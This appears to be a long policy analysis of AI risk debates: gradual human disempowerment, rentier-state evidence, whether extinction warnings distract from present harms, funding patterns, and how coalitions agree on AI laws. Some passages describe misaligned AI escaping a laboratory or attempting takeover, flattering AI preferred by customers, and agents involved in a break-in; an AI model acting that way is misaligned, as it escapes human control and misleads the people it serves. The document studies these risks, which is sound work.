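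The condition that AI replaces most labour is also hard to meet. If AI could do all office work but robots were still bad at nursing or repairing power lines, nurses and electricians could go on strike and the government would have to negotiate. Christiano and Acemoglu disagree about whether AI will do nearly everything, and how soon.

### Whether institutions serve only the people they need

Retired people are a good counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and medical care, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and human officials count their votes. Nobody knows whether elections would protect people as well if almost nobody's labour were needed.

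Rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, provide more direct evidence. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner recount how scholars of the Middle East summed up the theory of such states by reversing an old slogan to "no representation without taxation". *Position* (2026), which argues for token taxes (taxes on the units of text that AI models process), applies the theory to AI and predicts that states living on taxes from AI capital would lose their incentive to care for citizens.

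Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found a good deal of support for the theory. No country with high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960, and a meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers cut taxes and buy off opponents. A field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora fits this explanation, since a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not.

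Other researchers doubt the link between oil and autocracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used records going back to 1800 and found that the link disappeared or even reversed when they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Ross and a co-author replied that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered democracy only since then.

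Smith and Waldner think any oil curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers, became democracies late in the twentieth century. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* adds that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their peers. The researchers disagree partly because they measure oil wealth differently. Ross measures it per person, so he counts Mexico's as modest.

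The most important findings for AI are about countries that are already democracies. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes them more stable, while others find no such benefit or find that oil can help bring down poorer ones. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the matter. The comparison between oil and AI is also imperfect in several ways.

| | Oil states | A country where AI does most of the work | How the oil record may mislead |
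|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Mostly autocracies | Could be a long-established democracy | Overstates the danger |
| What the new income replaces | Taxes | Taxes, and also the work of soldiers and officials | Understates the danger |
| Who gets the money first | The state, where it owns the industry | Private companies, unless the state owns or taxes them | Says little about companies' power |
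| Other countries | Most still depend on their workers | Many could change at the same time | Understates the danger |

The evidence from oil-rich countries therefore makes it plausible that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers can stay in power longer, but it doesn't show that an established democracy stops serving its citizens once it has another source of money.

The more of its budget a government gets from taxing AI, the less it needs its citizens, much like an oil state. *Position* recommends passing token taxes early, before governments lose the incentive to pass them. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and cancel the benefits it was meant to fund.

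### Everyone, or nearly everyone

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own the AI companies and receive their profits, and others would lead the governments of the United States and China. If these few dozen people had honest AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power and could agree on how to prevent it. The post's guess is that all humans losing power to AI that does what people want is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

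The post also tries to make the best opposing case. With about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs, each owner might gain an advantage by giving AI more freedom than competitors do. Many customers might prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Cautious owners would keep some control, but their share of the world's wealth would shrink. This is possible, but it requires a great many powerful people to act against their own long-term interests.

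The dispute matters less to an ordinary citizen than it seems, because if a few dozen people controlled everything, the other eight billion would still have lost their influence, perhaps permanently. But it does affect which laws deserve the most attention, since competition law and protections against AI-assisted coups become more urgent if a small group is likely to end up in control.

### Whether people could reverse the decline

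According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people's loss of influence is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI alone isn't enough. For example, a city that relies on AI to run its buses still controls them if it can dismiss the operator and has staff who know the routes.

Jedlička's main complaint is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe scenarios in which each harm makes the next one worse and societies hardly fight back. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's social protections might soften the effects of job losses, and China's Communist Party could restrict how companies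 use AI. A permanent global decline would have to happen despite all of these differences.

He adds that people may act before AI can replace them. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments control it.

His examples show that resistance is common, but not that it succeeds. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička himself says that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit's group assumes that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolution. Strikes and protests are most effective while employers need workers and governments need human police, so resistance would have to come early.

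A similar problem affects the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can deal with a gradual danger as it appears, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them. This makes waiting especially risky when the harm is that voters lose their ability to act.

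### What would follow for policy

If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, paying people who lose their jobs will not be enough. Whether income support helps depends on how the disaster would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sequence of events in which displaced workers can no longer afford basic necessities. A reliable monthly payment would interrupt that sequence. It would do much less for citizens who were comfortable but powerless. In the theory of rentier states, generous public spending is one of the ways rulers keep people quiet.

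Protecting people's political power would then help prevent a catastrophe. A country could put the right to a share of AI income into its constitution, so that no government could cancel it without a referendum. It could require courts, police forces and armies to keep enough trained people to overrule their AI systems or carry on without them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. In the earlier illustration, measures that halved the chance of an irreversible decline would also halve the overall risk, from about 7 per cent to under 4, even if they saved no jobs.

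Such rules can go too far. According to the same post, refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI diagnosed cancer better than doctors did, requiring a doctor to approve every result might lead to more deaths. Keeping the power to withdraw the system would preserve human control with fewer deaths.

Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies might track how much tax revenue comes from a handful of companies, or how many benefit decisions a human official could still reverse. They would also need to know what level is dangerous, which Kasirzadeh leaves to later research. Until then, they could report that a country was becoming more fragile but not when it had to act.

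This makes the two agendas overlap more, but they still differ. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment would support independent courts, fair elections and limits on private power for nearly the same reasons as someone worried about democracy today. They would have less reason to support retraining, which does little for people's influence if AI can soon do the new jobs too. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications. An unfair loan decision is worth preventing even if it doesn't affect humanity's survival.

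### No protection against a sudden loss of control

A misaligned AI system could escape from a laboratory even in a country with full employment, honest elections and excellent courts. Good institutions might have passed strict safety laws beforehand, but democracy alone couldn't stop the system. Kasirzadeh accepts this, and for decisive risks she wants central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and emergency plans. Jedlička also concedes that AI systems could attempt a takeover whatever the public thought or did.

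The timescales may also differ. Kasirzadeh set her scenario in 2040, while Christiano fears an AI takeover within three years. If the companies prevented that takeover, they would have AI that reliably obeyed them, and everyone else would still need a way to influence the companies.

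## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from the other

People who read warnings about extinction do not seem to worry less about the harms AI is already doing. That settles only part of the distraction hypothesis, because money, expertise and legislators' time are limited in a way that worry is not. Even two policies that would work well together can compete for legislative hearings.

### Acemoglu and Alexander

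In *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in *The Washington Post*, Acemoglu (2021) argued that people should fear existing AI rather than what it might become. He wrote that narrow systems were already displacing workers, influencing bail decisions, distorting debate on social media and helping China's government watch the Uyghurs. He concluded that the best response was to recognise these costs and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

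The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present danger is no evidence against future danger. Climate change is already contributing to wildfires, but nobody thinks this proves it can't cause famine by 2100. He also checked Acemoglu's main statistic, that firms which increase their use of AI by 1 per cent cut hiring by about 1 per cent. The study behind it, which Acemoglu co-wrote, also found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

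Alexander is right about the logic. Acemoglu's one reason to doubt that superintelligence was coming was that nearly all progress had been in narrow tasks and involved nothing like true reasoning. But that was a point about timing, and it has become less convincing. His evidence on jobs is stronger now, because recent payroll figures for young workers are more worrying than anything he could cite in 2021.

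Some of Alexander's readers suggested a better version of the argument. The public has limited attention for AI. If present risks are bigger than future ones, as Acemoglu believes, he can reasonably ask for present risks to get a larger share of that attention, even if superintelligence is possible.

Alexander wrote in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (Astral Codex Ten) that two worries can be related in three ways. They can be complements, where more of one leads to more of the other. For example, news reports that the police fake evidence help campaigners against police brutality. They can be unrelated, like obstruction in Congress and new variants of Covid-19. Or they can be substitutes, where more of one leaves less of the other. Alexander couldn't think of a convincing pair of substitutes outside AI. Nobody tells people to stop worrying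 about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, and he saw no reason why AI should be the only exception.

The absence of such complaints is weaker evidence than he implies. He acknowledges that campaigners may have a tacit agreement not to attack each other's causes, and they could keep to it even if the causes did compete.

Warnings about extinction take attention from other AI causes only if they use more attention than they attract. Suppose a legislative committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and after such a warning starts spending 8 hours a year on catastrophic risks. If its total time on AI rises to 20 hours, present harms get 12, a gain of 2. If the total rises to 18, they still get 10. If it rises only to 16, they get 8, a loss of 2. The result could easily differ between a parliament, a newspaper and a charity.

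### The claim since ChatGPT

The argument became much more common in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The editorial that Price criticised, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, said that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. It makes AI seem all-powerful, which encourages countries to race for it, attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither effect requires attention to be limited, since executives could dominate the debate even if the public had unlimited attention for AI.

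In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that research reports from corporate laboratories direct regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios. They also thought the voluntary commitments companies made to President Biden that summer were toothless and hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the two kinds of risk affect each other. For instance, if apps designed to be addictive are worsening a mental health crisis, society will find every other threat harder to deal with. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two worries exclude each other, but editors still have to choose which risk to put on the front page.

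Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction hypothesis into a formal argument so that they could test its premises. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their version begins with four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
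- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

They found little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear does. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

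Swoboda and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Grunewald, which found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving grants. This rules out a collapse in interest, but since interest in everything to do with AI was rising at the time, present harms might have got more attention without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might prioritise cleaning the training data, which might do nothing about existential risk.

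Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the complaint in November 2026. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he told Mills (2026) that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he feared that if the panic about AI became entirely about death, nobody would be able to discuss anything else. He wanted policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about how AI is damaging schools but could also tutor every child. Two months earlier, Albergotti (2026) had warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blind belief in predictions of doom could lead people to miss economic and social upheaval.

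Mollick doesn't make Acemoglu's mistake of treating present harms as a reason to dismiss future ones. His position rests entirely on a factual claim about attention, and researchers can test at least part of that claim.

### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the best test so far. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, for which they registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

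One group in each study read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be combining how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. Study 3 covered capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers.

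| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
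| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change so large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average at the usual threshold of 0.05.

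The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also went up, though only one of those increases was clearly more than chance. Any general effect on concern about immediate harms was probably a small increase.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. It narrowly missed the threshold, and it is about as large, relative to its scale, as the increases in worry about existential risk. The drop is also plausible, because losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But Study 3, which had more participants, found a small change in the opposite direction. The drop is a good reason to run the experiment again, but it is not enough to conclude that the headlines distracted people.

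Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be worse than mass unemployment, so some people may have given lower ratings to scenarios they didn't believe, even though they were asked to assume the outcome had happened.

Study 2 also measured support for AI policies, which matters more to legislators than any of these ratings, but the published article doesn't report the result. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from years of news coverage. They also rated each risk separately, so they could raise every rating at once, whereas a government with a fixed budget can't increase spending on everything.

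Hoes interprets the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A review of research on human-like AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals from present risks, but leaves open whether it affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

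Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who favours resilience, has said publicly that he was wrong to think attention to one risk distracts from the other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him distinguishing two versions of the claim, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions that lobby for laws. Narayanan thinks the evidence has gone against both. He points out that campaigners on safety and on ethics have benefited from each other's work since Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

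Attention to present harms could also distract from extinction risk. A commenter on the post noted that the experiments do not establish whether stories about present harms reduce concern about extinction. Mowshowitz believes something like this has happened in Washington, where he says arguments about AI ethics have made officials hostile to the word "safety" and less willing to listen to warnings about catastrophe. This is one advocate's impression, but no survey of the public would detect such an effect on officials.

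### News coverage and research

Nobody has measured directly whether doomsday stories displace other stories about AI. Funding can increase the amount of AI coverage. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for reporting on AI. A newspaper that uses such a grant to hire an extra reporter could publish more about jobs and schools as well as about extinction. If the grant instead pays an existing reporter who would otherwise have covered labour, readers may learn less about jobs.

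Mollick said that journalists rarely include the views of workers and managers and rely on people in technology. That would be as true of stories about product launches as of stories about extinction risk, so fewer warnings about extinction would not necessarily bring more workers into the news.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Homophily, a measure of how far links between researchers stay within one field, was 83.1 per cent, and the few connections between safety and ethics depended on a handful of people.

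This separation makes it unlikely that many established ethics researchers are switching to safety. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, who can choose either field. If a safety organisation offers a young engineer $250,000 a year and a civil rights group can offer $100,000 for auditing hiring tools, she will probably take the safety job, even if no donor has cut the civil rights group's funding.

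### Who pays for which work

Alexander's most practical argument in 2021 was that long-term AI research did not take money from work on near-term risks. Its funding came from people who cared about existential risk, such as Elon Musk and the donors to the Long-Term Future Fund. He predicted that if those donors gave up on AI, they would spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, or in Musk's case on a more unusual project, rather than on algorithmic bias.

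Recent grants mostly support his view. Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Much of Coefficient's other money goes to global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and its partner foundation would give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for malaria. Coefficient has also pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to buy mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If Coefficient stopped funding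 AI safety, children at risk of malaria would be more likely to benefit than groups that study biased software.

Work on present harms has different backers. Ten philanthropies lead Humanity AI, according to its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), which offers $10 million for American projects on education, labour and the arts. In October 2026, more than 20 foundations launched a $1 billion effort to connect Americans with good jobs, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026).

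These donors also change their plans, but not necessarily because of concern about extinction. The Ford Foundation, which has an $18 billion endowment and has funded AI ethics groups, is moving more of its spending towards democracy. Its leaders are responding to the rise of autocracy and inequality, according to Pollard (2026), *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*. If an AI ethics group loses a Ford grant next year, the money may well have gone to work on elections instead.

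Money can move more easily between the two kinds of work when one organisation pays for both. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience", which includes technical work to reduce AI's risks, as a priority alongside curing diseases. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced that it had also given $50 million to 163 community organisations, such as arts groups and local news outlets. Its directors could spend more on community groups and less on technical safety, or the reverse.

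Funders could also spend much more on both near-term and long-term risks. At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, but it gave only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Shares are harder to spend than cash, but on those figures the foundation's caution limited both kinds of work far more than competition between them did.

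The total may also grow quickly. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan notes that this is a projection and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since listed its shares. If 1 per cent of the $40 billion went to present harms from AI, it would pay for Humanity AI's call 40 times over every year.

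Chen also describes this money as fragile, because many of AI safety's funders work at leading AI companies or have large investments in AI. A crash in share prices could shrink their giving just when they had promised the most. Foundations with more varied investments would probably lose less, so a crash could shift the balance of funding towards present harms even if no one changed their mind about which risks matter.

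### Elections and legislators' time

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that political spending on AI safety rose sharply before the 2026 midterm elections. The technology industry was the main opponent of these campaigns. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a political action committee (PAC) that began with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and set out to discourage AI regulation. By October it had gone a quarter without a new donation, and the safety groups had become a major source of campaign money. People who want rules on hiring software have little reason to regret this change, since Leading the Future would have opposed those rules too.

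Safety campaigners may even have reason to spend their money on advertisements about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that warnings about jobs and children mobilised them most and warnings about existential risk least. A campaign that acted on this finding would draw more attention to unemployment to win votes for laws against catastrophe. The winning candidates might not focus on the same risks in office as the advertisements did.

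Legislators' time is the resource most likely to run out, because money can't add weeks to a session. But different authorities can work in parallel. Hashim and Irwin report that in one week of October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, while a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. The report's assigned topics did not include jobs or discrimination, but the federal work did not stop the states from suing.

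If warnings about catastrophe were crowding out other laws, legislatures would be abandoning protections against present harms to pass laws on catastrophe. Colorado cut back its law on discrimination without passing a catastrophe law. The EU's delay to its high-risk rules looks more like crowding out, though lawmakers' stated reason was the lack of technical standards. Anthropic's draft bill, which would override some state laws, came closest to crowding out, but Congress has not passed it.

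## What agreement on a policy shows about priorities

Two legislators can vote for the same AI law and still disagree about which risk matters most. Each vote shows only that the legislator prefers the law to whatever would have happened without it.

People often make rules without agreeing on a ranking. Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, served on the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines. The commission relied on past practice because its members couldn't work out the right punishments from first principles. Breyer suggested that doubters rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, ask some friends to do the same, and compare the lists. He was sure the lists wouldn't match, but the commission still produced guidelines.

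### Agreeing on a decision but not on the reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) describes what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a particular decision, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Some people support strict liability for certain injuries because they think it is efficient, and others because they think it shares losses fairly or protects basic rights. People could support Weil's proposal for strict liability on AI for equally varied reasons.

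In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and then go on working together. He explains that when they disagree about an abstract question, they can turn to a more specific one. Two judges may have no common theory of criminal punishment but agree that the speed limit is 60 miles an hour and that the defendant broke it.

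People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases. Many Americans believe in racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. When legislators create an agency, they often agree that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave officials who took no part in the bargain to decide what those words require. Colorado's legislators did much the same when they required companies to offer human review of automated decisions where that is "commercially reasonable". Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions is crucial to making a constitution, and agreement on particular practices is crucial to living under it. An AI regulator needs agreement on particulars it can enforce, such as a duty to report a stolen model within 72 hours, because it can't enforce a principle that AI should be safe.

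Sunstein's account fits legislators better than campaigners. Legislators have to vote on the bill and will soon need their colleagues' support again, whereas a campaign group that stays out of a coalition loses only some influence.

### Rawls's stricter test

The philosopher John Rawls described a deeper and more durable kind of agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral views support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, where the Catholic Church based a right to religious freedom on human dignity, which it said people know through revelation and reason. An atheist can support the same right without believing in revelation.

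Sunstein considers the two ideas related but "far from the same". He is mostly interested in how people can agree on individual cases while disagreeing about general principles. He says Rawls is more interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particulars.

Rawls also expects the agreement to last when power shifts. He contrasts it with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that people keep only while the balance of power makes it in their interest. Two hostile states may honour a treaty because neither would gain by breaking it, then break it when conditions change. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither was strong enough to suppress the other. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the principle after becoming dominant.

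An overlapping consensus includes some agreement about priorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens who share one believe that their common political values normally outweigh their other values. Two people with an overlapping consensus on free elections would both refuse to cancel an election, whether the reason given was to protect jobs or to prevent an AI disaster. By contrast, an incompletely theorized agreement on a reporting deadline doesn't commit either person to putting the deadline ahead of anything else.

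A reporting deadline is too specific to be a principle of justice, but Rawls's test is still useful for judging support for ordinary laws. Suppose people who fear mass unemployment help pass a law requiring audits of AI models. The test is whether they would keep the law if they later won a large majority and no longer needed anyone else's votes.

### Where the two concerns could meet

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They proposed that researchers with near-term concerns and researchers with long-term concerns should cooperate on selected policies and keep their different reasons. In their view, this makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon. They suggested four areas:

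- Research norms: researchers could take more care before publishing work that others might misuse. Some would do so because they fear crime and disinformation, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced AI.
- Military AI: activists, lawyers and institutions with both kinds of concern had already spent years working on international rules.
- Public discourse: policies against AI-generated disinformation protect people's ability to make informed decisions, which they need for dealing with any risk.
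- Political autonomy: limits on hidden systems that shape people's behaviour would restrict commercial surveillance now. They would also make it harder for one generation to use technology to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas argue from history that experts have more influence when they cooperate. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, handled their concerns better by meeting at Asilomar in California in 1975 and setting shared standards.

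These cases suggest that cooperation is useful, but two examples can't show how much difference it made. The biologists also ran the laboratories, so they could carry out much of what they had agreed. AI researchers often lack that advantage, and those who want to restrict military AI have to persuade governments.

### How such agreements fail

Stix and Maas concede that such an agreement can break down when conditions change. People who have never discussed their reasons for agreeing may not know which change would end it. For example, support for the White House committee's 2016 advice depended on general AI being decades away.

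Quick agreement can also keep both groups from having the debate that would have led them to a better policy. For instance, they might agree on a yearly audit when a longer discussion would have convinced both that surprise inspections would find more. Stix and Maas also admit that they assume the underlying disagreements are intractable, but some may not be. Christiano and Marcus disagree about what will happen in the next few years, so events may settle much of their argument.

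Finally, people may agree only on wording that doesn't specify what a company should do. Stix and Maas contrast the statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that specifies safety tests. They call agreement on such vague principles the worst of both worlds, because it discourages people from arguing about their differences and still produces no policy.

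Their own proposal on research norms is open to this criticism. Almost any researcher could promise to take more care before publishing, but researchers may still disagree about whether a developer should be allowed to publish a powerful model's weights. The proposal on military AI is easier to turn into law, because a treaty can name the weapons it bans.

### A law that is nobody's first choice

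Two groups can sincerely support a law that neither would put first. In a simple example, group A worries most about unemployment and group B about loss of control, and each scores three policies by how much good it expects them to do. Two of the policies are job insurance, which pays people who lose work to AI, and compute limits, which cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model.

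| | Audits of AI models | Job insurance | Compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Group B | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The legislature has time for one bill. If the groups fight, each has an even chance of getting its favourite policy, which it scores 9, or the other group's favourite, which it scores 1, so each has an expected score of 5. Audits give each group a guaranteed 6, so both accept them. The two groups are then united behind audits, even though neither ranks audits first and they rank the other two policies in opposite orders.

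Their agreement depends on how strong each group thinks it is. If group A's chance of winning a fight is p, its expected score from fighting is

9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

This is more than 6 when p is above 62.5 per cent. If an election raised group A's chance of winning to 70 per cent, the group could expect 6.6 from a fight and would abandon the compromise, even though its opinion of audits hadn't changed. In Rawls's terms, the agreement was a *modus vivendi*. Overconfidence could also prevent a compromise. If each group believed it had a 65 per cent chance of winning, both would fight, and at least one would be wrong about its chances.

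The result also depends on the legislature having time for only one bill. If it could pass all three, both groups might vote for everything, because even the policy that each likes least does a little good. A reporter who wants to know the groups' priorities should therefore ask them to choose between job insurance and compute limits, since their support for audits would look the same if audits were both groups' first choice.

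### How strong the evidence is

Agreement can still be evidence of shared priorities. How strong it is depends on how often people with different priorities would have agreed anyway.

Suppose that in 100 of 200 pairs of people who work on AI policy, both people would put the same risk first, and in the other 100 they wouldn't. A pair picked at random then has a 50 per cent chance of sharing priorities. Every pair is asked about a rule that makes companies say when they use AI. The rule is cheap and popular, so both people support it in 95 of the pairs with shared priorities and 80 of the pairs without them. Of the 175 pairs that agree, 95 share priorities, which is 54 per cent. Learning that two people both support the rule therefore raises the probability that they share priorities by only 4 percentage points.

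Next, ask the pairs about a costly trade-off, such as taking $100 million from retraining programmes to pay for tests of frontier models. This time 70 of the pairs with shared priorities agree to it, but only 10 of the others do. Of the 80 pairs that agree, 70 have shared priorities, or 88 per cent. For anyone who starts from even odds, the general formula is

probability of shared priorities = s / (s + d)

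where s is the share of pairs with shared priorities that would agree, and d is the share of pairs with different priorities that would. The same reasoning works for pairs that fail to agree.

| Question | Pairs with shared priorities that agree | Pairs with different priorities that agree | Probability of shared priorities if a pair agrees | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
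| Costly trade-off | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why agreement is informative when it requires a sacrifice that people with different priorities would refuse to make. Marching for audits in the rain takes effort, but people worried about jobs and people worried about takeover might be equally willing to do it. Their presence would show that they care about audits, but not which risk they put first. A fine that only companies pay costs the campaigners nothing, so their support for it reveals even less about their priorities. Giving up retraining money is more informative, because somebody who puts unemployment first would want to keep it.

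Disagreement over a popular rule can be stronger evidence about people's priorities than agreement. If two people do not agree on the transparency rule, the probability that they share priorities falls from 50 to 20 per cent, whereas agreement raised it by only 4 points. But they may still share priorities and disagree only because one of them doubts that the rule would work.

A long list of shared proposals is also weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve agreements like the one on transparency would provide as much evidence as a single agreement on the trade-off only if they were independent of each other, and they rarely are. Someone who supports disclosure of AI use will probably also support disclosure of incidents, so the twelfth agreement may add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

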